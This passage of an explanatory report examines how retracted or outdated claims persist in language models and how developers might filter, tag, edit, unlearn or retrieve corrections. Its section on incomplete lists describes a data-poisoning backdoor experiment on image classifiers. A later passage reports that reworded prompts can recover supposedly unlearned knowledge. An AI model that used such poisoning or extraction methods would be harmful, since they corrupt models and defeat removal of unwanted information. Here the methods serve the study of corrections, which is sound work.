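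The pattern is suggestive at best, because the models differ in much more than their training data. Scores also depended heavily on settings. Sonnet 5.5 scored 51 per cent with extended reasoning off but only 9 per cent with it on, when many of its answers named both provinces, the old one first. The strict scoring also hides partial successes. Fable 5.1 gave the new province alone in only 2 per cent of its answers but mentioned it in 86 per cent, usually by giving the old province and then adding that it had changed.

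Some of the old answers may also have been reasonable, because a question that names an abolished district can sound like a question about the old map. When Phan and Nguyen asked about wards by their new names instead, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 gave the new province first 85 to 93 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave only the old province for 82 per cent of the names that had also existed before the reform.

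#### What the controls caught

Naming the reform in a question can prompt a model to change its answer, and some models did so on the controls, where the answer should have stayed the same. Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 placed some unchanged wards in a neighbouring province, which lowered their accuracy on those wards by about 20 percentage points. They made the same mistake when the question included only a date.

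Phan and Nguyen also tested models that hadn't learned about the reform. One, MiniMax-M3, went from 0 to 43 per cent correct on changed wards when the question named the reform, but stayed below 10 per cent when the question gave only a date. It probably guessed a likely neighbour once it knew that provinces had merged. Asking a model whether a paper "has been retracted" could similarly prompt it to guess yes, so a test of whether falsehoods fade needs neutral questions as well.

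The models also learned the new provinces better than the new wards. GPT-6 correctly named the successor of each of the 29 provinces that had merged into a province with a different name. But it named the new ward for only 40 per cent of the renamed wards, even when the question mentioned the reform. DeepSeek and several others gave the right new province for most of the changed wards, but almost never the right new ward. A model might similarly learn that a journal had retracted the stroke trial without revising the dosage advice or cost estimates that other documents had based on it.

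#### Why this is only a proxy

The old map was correct until 30 June 2025, so stating that date resolves its conflict with the new map, as it would for any outdated fact. This doesn't work for an invented trial, because the claim that it took place was never true.

The amounts of text also differ from those in a retraction. Decades of ordinary writing use the old provinces, which makes the old answer unusually hard to displace. But the reform produced laws, official tables and new addresses for a whole country, which makes it easier to displace. Because these differences have opposite effects, the percentages don't apply to retracted claims.

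Phan and Nguyen didn't examine any training data, and most of their results come from single runs. When they ran the unprompted questions three times with Sonnet 5.5, only 56 per cent of the items got the same score each time. The study does offer a workable design, though, with an exact date, official answers, built-in controls and questions that other researchers can ask next year's models.

### What repeated audits can show

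Some organisations already test successive chatbots on false claims. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, regularly asks leading chatbots about falsehoods spreading in the news. These audits help show what users are likely to encounter, but they are a poor measure of whether old falsehoods fade from training data, because the claims change with the news and the chatbots can usually search the web. If the failure rate rises from one year to the next, the newer claims may be harder, the search results may be worse, or the chatbots may be declining fewer questions.

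TruthfulQA, a 2022 test of common misconceptions, uses the same questions for every model, so scores are comparable, but most of its myths have no single date of correction. The questions and answers have also been public for years, so a newer model may do better because its training data included them or because its developer used the test to tune the model.

An audit could combine the two approaches by keeping part of its question set fixed and private, recording when each claim was corrected, and testing every new model with search switched off. It would also need lasting access to older models. Developers retire commercial models after a few years, so open-weight models are safer for a long series.

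### How model-written text can bring a claim back

A falsehood that survives in one model can also reach the next through text the first model writes. If someone uses the first model to write an article that repeats the false claim, a crawler may collect the article for a later training corpus. Developers also deliberately generate text with models to train new ones. François Chollet, an AI researcher, told Freethink that this is "definitely a real phenomenon" and that he expects it to cause more problems as datasets include more model-written text.

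How much damage this does depends partly on how the software chooses its words. Suppose a corpus contains $n$ documents with the false claim and $m$ with the correct one, so that under the frequency rule a model gives the false version with probability $p = n/(n+m)$. The model then writes $k$ new documents on the subject. If the software picks the false version at random with probability $p$, the expected share of false documents in the enlarged corpus is

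$$\frac{n + kp}{n + m + k} = p,$$

exactly what it was before. But if the software always picks the more probable version, every new document takes the side that was already ahead. With 70 new documents, the shares would be as follows.

| Original documents | False share at the start | After 70 random picks, on average | After 70 picks of the likelier version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 false, 10 correct | 86% | 86% | 93% |
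| 36 false, 34 correct | 51% | 51% | 76% |
| 34 false, 36 correct | 49% | 49% | 24% |

Chatbots are probably somewhere between the two, since they usually but not always give the same answer to a factual question. This simple calculation ignores web search and human editing, but it suggests that model-written text could help to correct well-known myths, where correct documents already outnumber false ones, and make obscure retracted claims harder to displace. In the first row, it would have taken 50 more correct documents to match the number of false ones at the start, and 120 after models had repeated the false claim 70 times.

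#### How common is it?

There is plenty of model-assisted text in which this could happen. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate that 89 per cent of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed signs of model assistance. In most cases, that assistance could be anything from polishing an abstract to writing whole paragraphs, so the figure doesn't estimate how many papers contain a claim that came from a model.

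Fabricated references are better evidence that models' errors get into the literature. The same researchers had previously audited PubMed Central's open-access articles and flagged thousands of references that looked plausible but apparently didn't exist. In one article on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. If editors and reviewers miss a reference to a paper that doesn't exist, they will probably also miss a sentence that repeats the finding of a retracted paper. But these references are new errors, so their number doesn't show how often models bring back old ones.

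Vegetative electron microscopy may be a real example. Snoswell and colleagues counted 22 papers with the phrase on Google Scholar in April 2025, and the phrase had become more frequent in the 2020s, after GPT-3 learned it. The papers from 2017 and 2019 predate GPT-3, and some later ones could also be mistranslations, or copies of the earlier papers' wording. It isn't publicly known whether a chatbot suggested the *Cureus* article's reference to bixonimania or the researchers found it some other way.

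No one has traced the error in either case all the way from a model to a published text and then into a newer model. This would be especially hard for an ordinary retracted finding, because a model that repeats the finding often doesn't mention the paper it came from. An invented word such as "bixonimania" is easier to trace. Researchers could count the pages that use it in each new crawl snapshot, separating those that explain the hoax from those that still describe a disease.

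## Can a data pipeline pass corrections on?

A data pipeline can pass some corrections on, because there are free, machine-readable lists of retracted papers. A developer can check every document against such a list before training, without waiting for a crawler to find the retraction notice. The check works as well on a crawl snapshot from 2018 as on a new one. It is good at catching copies of the retracted paper, but it misses most later texts that repeat the finding.

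No developer of a major language model seems to have said publicly that it uses retraction data this way. Ettinger and colleagues describe in great detail how they prepared Olmo 3's training data, and they apparently mention no such step. Some search tools, including Consensus and Elicit, do use retraction data. Publishers that sell AI companies access to whole journal archives could mark retracted papers before delivering them, but none seems to have announced that it does.

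### Correction signals that software can read

The best-known list is the Retraction Watch database, which Crossref bought in September 2023 and made free. EASE's *Crossref acquires and opens Retraction Watch data* (2023) reports that the database then held about 43,000 retractions, compared with only 14,000 in Crossref's own records. Crossref's documentation page *Retraction Watch* describes a file that lists each paper's title, journal, authors, retraction date and reasons for retraction, plus its DOI and PubMed number when available. Retraction Watch updates the file every working day. The file also covers some corrections and expressions of concern, though less completely. Because it includes occasional reinstatements too, a pipeline has to use each paper's latest status.

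Publishers can also report retractions to Crossref themselves. Tesseract Academy's *Science has no Shepard's* (2026), from an organisation that audits public registers, compared Retraction Watch's list with Crossref's metadata in August 2026. Retraction Watch listed 60,247 DOIs as retracted and Crossref listed 78,907. Of the 80,705 DOIs on at least one list, 72 per cent were on both. That figure may overstate how far publishers and Retraction Watch agree, because Crossref's interface now also supplies Retraction Watch's records.

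Merging several lists would catch more papers, but it can also remove corrections. Tesseract Academy found that the OpenAlex index flags 94.5 per cent of retraction notices as retracted, so a developer who deleted everything with that flag would lose the notices along with the papers. In about a quarter of Crossref's retraction records, the notice has the same DOI as the paper, so even a careful DOI filter might remove both. RetractBASE, an open database that merges several sources, has more than 130,000 records, but many of them are notices. For the journal *PLOS ONE*, it lists 1,095 retracted articles and 1,096 notices.

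In PubMed, NLM labels a retracted paper "Retracted Publication" and its notice "Retraction Notice", and links each to the other. It also links articles to their errata. If the error is in the body of the article, however, PubMed only adds the link, so software can identify the paper but not the sentence to change. PubMed Central's help page *FTP Service* describes download lists with a yes-or-no flag for retraction, so a developer could drop the retracted articles by reading one column.

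NISO's recommended practice would put similar information into the papers themselves. It defines 23 pieces of metadata for a retracted paper and 20 for its notice, and recommends that publishers embed them in web pages and PDFs. A pipeline would have to read this metadata before text extraction, which normally discards it. The label "RETRACTED:" in a paper's title includes a colon partly so that software can distinguish a retracted article from one called "Retracted Teeth". But the practice doesn't cover ordinary corrections. It recommends but doesn't require a reason for each retraction, and there is no agreed set of categories, so software may not be able to tell a fabricated result from a duplicate publication.

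Wikipedia's revision histories contain dated versions of each page. Shi and colleagues found the pages to examine by matching a Crossref log of Wikipedia links to DOIs against Retraction Watch's list. A developer could use the same method to find citations of retracted papers in an old Wikipedia dump, or just use a newer dump. Neither would fix a false sentence that is still on the live page. Revision histories are hard to use for other kinds of correction, because an editor may delete a sentence because it is false or only to shorten the page.

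### Matching documents to the list

The most reliable way to find a retracted paper is by its identifier. CRAN's *Detect Retracted References in Documents and Bibliographies*, a tool for people checking their own manuscripts, looks up exact DOIs and PubMed numbers first and then tries approximate matches. A training pipeline also has to check where in a document the DOI appears, because searching the full text would match every paper that cites the retracted one, including those that criticise it.

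Many copies have no usable identifier, but the title and year can be enough to match them to a paper. Gracia got accurate matches by using only unique titles of at least 30 characters, since a short title such as "Stroke prevention" could belong to many papers. The pipeline can then use MinHash to search for near-duplicates of each copy it has found. This finds copies whose title page is missing, but not short excerpts. A 250-word abstract contains only about 5 per cent of the five-word runs in a 5,000-word paper, so their similarity is far below any usual threshold.

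Suppose the invented finding that a supplement halves the risk of stroke appears in 100 documents. Thirty are copies of the paper, 20 of them with a DOI, and the other 70 are later texts that repeat the finding. Another 15 documents contradict it in similar wording. The last column of the table gives the probability of the false version under the frequency rule, assuming that near-duplicate matching finds every remaining copy.

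| | Documents with the claim | Probability of the false version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No filter | 100 | 87% |
| After a DOI filter | 80 | 84% |
| After near-duplicate matching as well | 70 | 82% |

Near-duplicate matching finds all of the copies instead of two thirds, but the model would still be very likely to learn the claim. The filter might help even less in a real corpus. If deduplication had already reduced the 30 copies to three, removing those three would leave 70 of the 73 documents.

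The later texts are much harder to find. Some never cited the paper, and most of those that did cite it have lost their reference lists in peS2o. A developer could search by keyword for texts about the supplement and strokes, then have a language model classify each one as asserting, denying or merely mentioning the finding. That would be expensive for tens of thousands of retracted papers, but probably affordable for a few hundred dangerous medical claims.

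### Delete, replace, label or repeat?

The simplest way to handle a matched document is to delete it. But this removes the paper's sound parts along with the false finding, and the model loses a chance to learn that the paper existed and was retracted. It also removes findings that may be true, such as those in papers retracted only for duplicate publication. A developer could use the retraction reasons in Retraction Watch's file to keep such papers.

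Deleting every document that contains a given phrase does more damage. A filter for "supplement" and "stroke" might catch all 70 later texts, but it would also remove the 15 documents that contradict the finding, along with unrelated research on the supplement's safety. Filtering out "vegetative electron microscopy" would remove both the papers that use the phrase and the articles explaining that it is nonsense. That loss may be acceptable for an invented term, but a filter for "vaccines" and "autism" would remove the large studies that found no link, leaving the model less able to answer a worried parent's questions.

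Replacement works well when an official corrected version exists. The EU publishes consolidated versions of its laws that include later corrections, but EurlexResources, a dataset of EU law for training language models, contains the acts as first published. Of the 2,082 corrections Gracia could test, 1,989 (95.5 per cent) were for passages that still had the error in the dataset. For example, the French version of one directive requires employers to keep records for at least one year instead of two. Gracia had to change his search rule after it failed its first check, and he co-founded a company that sells related tools. He suggests adding a field to each document that points to its correction or retraction notice, so that dataset builders can decide what to do with the document.

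Retracted papers rarely have a corrected version. PubMed links some of them to a republished article, as with the 2013 trial of the Mediterranean diet, and a pipeline could follow those links. The invented stroke trial has no corrected version to replace it.

Labelling keeps both the paper and the fact of its retraction. It adds almost no training time, but training software often cuts long documents into pieces, so a label at the top may be missing from the piece that states the result. The label should therefore appear near the claim and explain what is wrong with it. Even such a label may not be enough, since the disclaimers that Slocum and colleagues tested had little effect on plausible falsehoods.

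The last option is *upsampling*, which means including the corrected information more often than it occurs naturally. In the stroke example, a developer who had removed the 30 copies could repeat the 15 contradicting documents five times. The false version would then have a probability of

$$\frac{70}{70 + 5 \times 15} \approx 48\%.$$

If the copies stayed in the data, it would take seven repetitions to get below half. Olmo 3's developers already repeat their highest-scoring web documents up to seven times, so this is not extreme. But a retraction notice that never mentions strokes would have no such effect, however often the model trained on it. Exact repetition is also less useful than varied text, because it can make a model forget faster.

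A developer could instead use a language model to write new documents that explain each correction. Slocum and colleagues needed at least 2,000 documents, or about a million tokens, to change what a model asserted about one claim. At that rate, correcting 60,000 retracted papers would take 60 billion tokens, about 1 per cent of Olmo 3's training mix. This is only a rough guide, because fine-tuning on one claim differs from pretraining on thousands, but it suggests that the amount of computing required isn't the main obstacle.

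Deciding what to claim in the documents is harder. A retraction often establishes only that a study's data are unreliable. A language model writing thousands of corrections could easily turn "there is no good evidence that the supplement prevents strokes" into "the supplement does not prevent strokes", which may be a new unsupported claim.

### Why an incomplete list matters

If a developer removes most of the bad documents and retrains the model from scratch, much of the harm may still remain. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) reports this result for image classifiers.

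In their first test, they added a small white patch to 1 per cent of the training images and labelled all of these as the same class. The model learned to put any image with the patch in that class. They then removed some of the manipulated images and retrained the model. It did no better on images with the patch until they had removed at least 80 per cent of the manipulated set.

In the second test, they swapped the labels of half the images in two similar classes, such as cats and dogs. Here retraining helped steadily as they removed more of the wrong labels. A likely reason for the difference is that half of the cats and dogs still had the right label, so each removal raised the share of correct labels. In the first test, nothing in the training data taught the model to ignore the patch, so even when few patched examples remained, they were the only evidence of what the patch meant.

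The frequency rule gives the same contrast for text. If 100 documents assert a false claim and none contradict it, removing 80 of them leaves its share at 100 per cent. If 15 documents contradict it, the same removal lowers its share from 87 to 57 per cent. An obscure retracted finding that nobody has disputed is therefore more like the white patch, and a partial list may do little to correct it.

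But the 80 per cent figure itself doesn't carry over to language models. Image classifiers usually go through their training set many times, while a language model may read most documents only once and forget facts that it rarely encounters. Twenty scattered mentions might be too few for it to learn the finding. Goel and colleagues think the problem they study is relevant to language models, but they tested only images.

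They also tried methods that repair the existing model without retraining it. One of these, Selective Synaptic Dampening, weakens the parameters that matter most to the known bad examples. It removed the effect of the patch with only 10 per cent of the bad images identified, probably because a few parameters linked the patch to the wrong class. It did not help with the confused labels, though, and in the patch test it lowered the model's accuracy on other images by between 3 and 9 percentage points. Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, also report success with 10 per cent of the corrupted data identified, but their main test on language models aimed to remove knowledge about particular people.

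#### Can software complete the list?

A developer could try to predict which papers deserve retraction before a journal acts. Chen, Ayoobi and colleagues (2025), in *Pub-Guard-LLM*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to do this from a biomedical paper's title, abstract and details such as its authors' reputations. It achieved an average F1 score of 76 out of 100 on five test sets. (F1 combines the share of retracted papers found with the share of warnings that are right.)

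That is better than the other models they tested, but not good enough to delete papers automatically. Between 22 and 39 per cent of the papers in the test sets were retracted, far more than in the literature as a whole. On the general test set, the F1 score was 69. If precision and recall were both 69 per cent, the model would have wrongly flagged about 9 per cent of the unretracted papers. In a collection of a million papers, 2,000 of them retracted, it would find about 1,400 of those and wrongly flag about 90,000 others. It might also penalise researchers from less famous universities, since Chen and colleagues found that using reputation improves the predictions but can introduce bias. It would be more useful for choosing which papers a person should check first.

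### Removing a topic and removing a claim

Filtering can keep a whole topic out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing text that could help someone make biological weapons. They picked out documents with a list of suspicious terms, then checked those with a classifier. The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed material but showed no noticeable loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted learning the material afterwards, through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text.

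This is good evidence that what a developer leaves out of pretraining can have a large and lasting effect. But removing one retracted claim is a different task in several ways:

- Biological weapons have a distinctive vocabulary. "The supplement prevents strokes" and "the supplement does not prevent strokes" use almost the same words, so a filter has to recognise which side a document takes.
- A topic filter can afford to remove some harmless documents. A filter for a false claim has to keep the documents that correct it.
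- A dangerous procedure may need many details from different sources, and a few missed documents may not supply them all. A single sentence can state the whole of a false finding.
- The filtered models succeeded by not knowing the answer. A user who asks about the supplement needs a correct answer, or at least an honest admission of uncertainty, and a model that has learned nothing about it may guess.

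The filter also didn't stop the models from using the dangerous information when it was in the prompt. Likewise, a model trained without the stroke trial could still repeat its finding if a search tool fetched an uncorrected copy.

### Tags for source, date and status

A developer who doesn't want to delete documents can tag each one with its source, date or current status. No published experiment seems to have tested whether a retraction tag in pretraining stops a model from asserting the retracted finding. Gracia's labels worked well on larger models, but they were in the prompt rather than the pretraining data. Several experiments with other tags are relevant, though.

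Bhuwan Dhingra, Jeremy Cole and colleagues put the year in front of news articles while training a T5 model (*Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, 2022). This helped the model recall facts from a given period and made it less overconfident about later ones. Date tags could therefore help a model learn who held an office in which year. They are less useful for a paper that was false from the start, and they require the date of the text itself, which a crawl often doesn't provide.

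Source tags can make training more efficient. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Tianyu Gao, Alexander Wettig and colleagues put each document's web address in front of it for most of the training run, then left the addresses out at the end so that the model would also work without them. Their 1.6-billion-parameter model matched one trained without addresses on about 50 per cent more data. Putting "wikipedia.org" in the prompt also made its output less harmful. But a source tag would help little with a retracted paper from a respected journal, because the journal's good papers would have the same tag.

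A developer could deal with that case by marking each scientific paper as standing or withdrawn and using the "standing" mark whenever the model answers a question. Unlike a retraction banner, the mark would also be present when the model is in use. Tomasz Korbak, Kejian Shi and colleagues tested something similar in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). They marked passages of training text as good or bad according to an automatic score for problems such as offensive language. When the model continued from the "good" mark, it produced up to ten times less of the unwanted content. Marking papers also resembles the one approach that worked for Slocum and colleagues, in which the model accepted false facts only after an instruction to do so. However, later texts that repeat a retracted finding would still have the "standing" mark unless the developer found those too.

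A tag might also change how much a model learns from the text that follows it. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on definitions that each began with one of two meaningless tags. Other training text agreed with the definitions after one tag and contradicted those after the other. They then trained the models on new definitions that no other training text confirmed or contradicted, and the models made more use of those with the tag that had marked reliable definitions.

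If this also works in pretraining, a developer might not need to write corrections for all 60,000 retracted papers. It could tag them all, add thorough corrections for a few thousand, and test whether the model also stops asserting the other papers' findings.

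## Can a model be corrected after training?

Retraining a large model every time a journal retracts a paper would cost far too much, so developers need another way to correct a model after training. They can edit the parameters that store a fact, train the model further, or supply the correction by retrieval when a user asks a question. Editing takes little computation but has done badly in recent tests. Further training can quite thoroughly change what a model asserts, though training it to forget is less reliable. Retrieval handles large numbers of corrections best, if the search finds the right correction and the model uses it.

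### Editing the parameters that store a fact

Knowledge editing changes a small set of a model's parameters so that the model completes a particular sentence differently. The best-known early methods are ROME (2022) and MEMIT (2023), and most later ones use the same approach. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains it with an unfinished sentence about a French actress, "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is".

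A model processes text in layers and represents each token as a list of numbers. A procedure called causal tracing finds the token and the layer where a change affects the answer most. The token is usually the last one in the subject's name, here "Darrieux". Let $k$ be the numbers that enter a parameter matrix $W$ at that layer, so that $Wk$ comes out. The editor searches for an output $m$ that would make the model answer "English" instead of "French", then changes the matrix by some $\Delta$ so that $(W+\Delta)k = m$. The smallest change that achieves this is

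$$\Delta = \frac{(m - Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}.$$

For any other input $k'$, the output then shifts by

$$\Delta k' = (m - Wk)\,\frac{k^{\top}k'}{k^{\top}k},$$

which is zero if $k'$ has nothing in common with $k$ and grows as the two become more alike. An edit about one supplement could therefore change the model's answers about a similar one. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) found this pattern across five methods: edits did more damage to facts whose inputs lay close to the edited one.

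Real methods limit the damage by penalising changes to a sample of other facts. AlphaEdit, a successor to MEMIT, allows only changes that leave the sampled facts unchanged. The sample can't cover every fact, so edits still alter some facts outside it, and *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) cites work showing that these alterations accumulate over successive edits.

#### Does an edit reach the claim's implications?

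Editing one fact in a trained model mostly doesn't change the facts that follow from it. *SUIT* (2025) reports results on RippleEdits, a benchmark of facts that should change along with an edited one. After single edits about well-known subjects, models edited with MEMIT, AlphaEdit and the paper's own method got between 19 and 26 per cent of the logically implied facts right. On one type of question that combines the edited fact with another fact, all three scored zero. Slocum and colleagues similarly found that AlphaEdit, used on a 70-billion-parameter model, often changed one aspect or consequence of a fact and left the rest as it was.

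An edit may not hold when the question takes another form. Liu and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Qwen2.5 7B with each of nine methods. After the MEMIT edits, the model completed 93 per cent of the sentences in one dataset with the new answer, but labelled only 37 per cent of the same statements as true. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that ROME's success rate on another dataset fell from 96 to 74 per cent under more realistic testing, even with one edit at a time.

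Retractions are also hard to edit into a model, because editing requires a new answer and a retraction often supplies none. Liu and colleagues tried editing with negated sentences, such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English". When they asked for the mother language, the models often answered "English". Depending on the method, this happened in 76 to 86 per cent of cases on one dataset with Llama 3 8B, and in 34 to 56 per cent on another. The edit apparently links the subject to "English", and the "not" has little effect. Editing in "The supplement does not halve the risk of stroke" might therefore strengthen the false claim that it does.

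#### What happens after many edits

Retraction Watch lists some 60,000 retracted papers, so a correction method has to work for many edits. To test this, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, built WikiBigEdit, a set of 506,035 questions and answers taken from changes to the database Wikidata between February and July 2024. ROME and MEMIT broke the model within a few hundred updates. WISE, a method designed for long series of edits, didn't break the model, but within 10,000 updates the model was no more accurate than before editing.

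MEMIT lasted longer in Liu and colleagues' experiment, where it still worked after 2,000 edits, perhaps because they applied the edits in batches of 100 and so changed the model only 20 times. They also protected earlier edits during each new batch. Newer methods don't seem to have solved the problem, though. The one proposed in *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) scored 67 per cent after 20 successive edits to Llama 3.1 8B and 59 per cent after 40.

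The damage can also be easy to miss. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits to two 7-billion-parameter models. In three of the five combinations of model and method, the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell to about what guessing would give. The success rate on the edited facts stayed at 100 per cent throughout, so a developer who tested only those facts would not have noticed the drop.

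Anand also tested whether the edited models could still judge documents about unedited facts. For each question, the search returned one correct document, one outdated one and one misleading one. The Qwen model answered 59 per cent of the questions correctly before the MEMIT edits and 45 per cent after them. A cautious form of fine-tuning left the MMLU score unchanged, but accuracy in this test still fell to 47 per cent. The test is harsher than an ordinary search, because every question came with two bad documents. But the results suggest that developers can't assume editing and retrieval will work well together.

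### Training on corrected text

Ordinary fine-tuning did better than the specialised editing methods on WikiBigEdit. Thede and colleagues used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters fixed. This worked well for about the first 100,000 updates, but accuracy then fell back to its starting level or below. Averaging the new matrices with the old ones after each round preserved the gains through all 500,000 updates.

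These updates were single questions with short answers. For a claim with wider consequences, the synthetic documents of Slocum and colleagues are better evidence. Models trained on them not only used the new claim in related tasks but usually kept to it when another model argued against it. Longer reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, made little difference. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell true statements from false ones by the model's internal activity. Except for the most absurd claims, it mostly rated the new claim as true and the old one as false, so the training had done more than add a second answer. (A stricter classifier could still pick out most of the implanted claims as different from genuine knowledge.)

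All of these implanted claims were false, and a true correction should be at least as easy to teach, since it fits better with everything else the model has learned. The difficulty is finding enough to write in the training documents, because "The journal has withdrawn this trial" provides much less material than a detailed story about baking temperatures.

Correcting a model can also make it bring up the new claim in answers to unrelated questions. To counter this tendency, Slocum and colleagues mixed ordinary web pages into the training data and put a special marker at the start of each synthetic document.

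*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) takes a related approach, teaching a model each new fact through a story and questions that require reasoning about it. Over five successive batches, the model lost only a little of what it had learned from earlier ones, and its MMLU score didn't fall. Five batches is a short series, but this result and the others suggest that a correction is more useful with explanations and consequences than as a bare replacement sentence.

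### Training a model to forget

Unlearning methods aim to make a model behave as if it had never been trained on the unwanted text. The simplest method, gradient ascent, does the opposite of pretraining by adjusting the parameters to make that text less probable. It is usually combined with training on other text to preserve the model's general abilities.

As with filtering, even complete success would leave the model without a correct answer about the supplement. In practice, forgotten facts also tend to return.

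In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied this with a model that had learned 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors. They made it forget ten of the authors, then trained it further on one of two harmless sets of questions. One set covered other details of the forgotten authors, such as their birthplaces. The other contained questions about the full names of different authors, in the same form as the forgotten questions about names.

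Similarly worded questions about other people restored more of the forgotten names than questions about the forgotten authors' birthplaces did, even though the birthplace questions contained the names. With gradient ascent at one setting, the similarly worded questions restored names after a few training steps, while the birthplace questions restored none. The researchers found that similarly worded text changes the parameters in much the same direction as the forgotten text would.

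A developer could therefore make a model forget the claim that the supplement halves the risk of stroke, then undo the work by training it on true sentences about other treatments that halve other risks. Medical fine-tuning data would contain many such sentences. Paraphrasing the unwanted text in many ways before unlearning helped considerably in Yoon and colleagues' tests. However, the model they tested had learned about the authors in fine-tuning, so the results may differ for a claim that a model picked up from many sources in pretraining.

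It is also hard to tell whether further training has restored a fact or just made the model better at guessing. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026), which studies a simpler kind of model, addresses this by retraining a second model without the facts and giving both models the same further training. It counts only the difference between the two models as recovery.

Yoon and colleagues cite several studies in which unlearned models revealed the forgotten information when researchers rephrased or translated the question. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that emphasising certain key words in the prompt recovered supposedly forgotten knowledge without any change to the model's parameters. These researchers were trying to extract the information, but an ordinary user might find a wording that reveals it by accident.

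Keeping text out of pretraining seems to last longer, judging by how well the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted relearning.

### Supplying the correction at answer time

Retrieval leaves the false claim in the model's parameters but gives the model better information when it answers a question. On WikiBigEdit, it was clearly the most accurate correction method. Thede and colleagues stored every update as a question with its answer, and gave the model the two stored entries most similar to each new question. Accuracy was nearly perfect on the stored questions, 79 per cent on reworded ones and 66 per cent on versions written in the voice of a character such as a detective or a pirate. Answering took at most twice as long.

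Answers to questions that combined two updates hardly improved. To answer which company makes the product that podcasts are named after, a system needs one entry linking podcasts to the iPod and another linking the iPod to Apple. The search found both entries for only about 10 per cent of such questions. Likewise, a search about the cost of a stroke prevention programme might not find a retraction notice for a trial of a supplement that the programme relies on.

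The stored entries also contained no uncorrected copies. A web search has no such guarantee.

#### Several unmarked copies and one notice

Schuster and colleagues tested how 13 open-weight models respond when sources in the prompt disagree. They used conflicting tables of facts about invented people, places and products, so that the models could not rely on memorised answers. With one table from each source, models generally preferred the government's to a social media user's. When two social media users supplied identical tables, every model switched to their version, with an average shift of 34 percentage points. Showing one user's table twice had almost the same effect (30 points), even though it added no new source.

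Suppose a search for the supplement returns four unmarked copies of the stroke trial and one retraction notice. The model then reads the same paper's finding four times. The notice may not mention strokes at all, and it may also lack the advantage that the government had in the experiment, since the copies are formal scientific papers, perhaps on university websites.

A search tool could reduce the problem by treating the copies as one source. When Schuster and colleagues merged the two identical tables into one and listed both users above it, the models again preferred the government, and the average shift was only 6 points. For the stroke trial, the tool could show the paper once, with its retraction status beside the title.

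Fine-tuning one small model, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79 per cent. Telling the models to ignore repetition was less effective. The tests used forced-choice questions about invented facts, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a real search.

After a retraction, the right answer is also often that the question can't be answered, but the models seldom gave that answer. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", eight of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 10 per cent, although nothing in the prompt showed which table was right.

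Labels naming each source may help a little. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, warns that several retrieved copies may come from one article, so their agreement isn't independent evidence. But in one system the review describes, keeping the source labels raised accuracy by 2.1 points on one set of questions and lowered it by 0.7 points on another.

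#### When a model keeps to what it memorised

Even a clear correction in the prompt does not always override what the model learned in training. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and asked for the capital of Poland. On average, the models gave the memorised answer only 24 per cent of the time. The rate varied from 7 per cent for company founders and headquarters to 58 per cent for official languages, partly because smaller models had never learned many of the founders.

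Larger models more often answered from memory instead of following the prompt. About half of the models also did this more often when asked about more frequently mentioned countries, although this pattern disappeared in the largest model tested. A fluent passage supporting the false statement made every model more likely to follow the prompt, by a median of 19 points.

The question's wording could matter more than any of this. Changing only how the question began altered one model's reliance on memory by 95 points, according to the results section (the abstract gives a maximum of 80). Further training after pretraining had no consistent effect either. It made the Qwen3 models follow the prompt more and one version of the Ministral models follow it less.

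This is somewhat encouraging for an obscure retracted finding, because the model has probably learned it only weakly and a well-written correction in the prompt should usually override it. But the statements that these models followed were false, so a model that readily follows a correction will presumably follow an unmarked copy of the stroke trial just as readily. A whole paper is also much more like the fluent supporting passage than a two-line notice is.

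#### Organising what the search returns

Özer and Yıldız (2025), in *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict*, studied a similar problem with facts that were once true, such as which team an athlete played for in a given year. They took questions that Llama 3.1 70B had answered correctly from memory and gave it the latest version of the relevant Wikipedia page. It then got 24 per cent of them wrong. Retrieving only the most relevant passages reduced the error rate to 10 per cent.

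In another approach, the model first extracted the facts from the page into a list with a date for each, then answered from that list. This did about as well as retrieval on those questions, and slightly better on questions the model had originally got wrong (81 per cent correct, against 77). The advantage was larger with two smaller models. For retracted papers, a list like this could have a column for retraction status.

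### Checking a retraction database before answering

A search tool can check the DOI of every paper it finds against Retraction Watch's list and attach the result before passing the papers to the model, so detecting a retraction doesn't have to depend on the model. The data needed for this often exists soon after the retraction. MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation*, from a cancer centre in New York, describes a breast cancer paper retracted in May 2025 that both the publisher and PubMed had correctly marked as retracted.

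The best evidence that such checks help is still MIT Technology Review's small test, in which Consensus cited far fewer retracted papers after it added retraction data. But the company may have changed other things in the two months between the tests.

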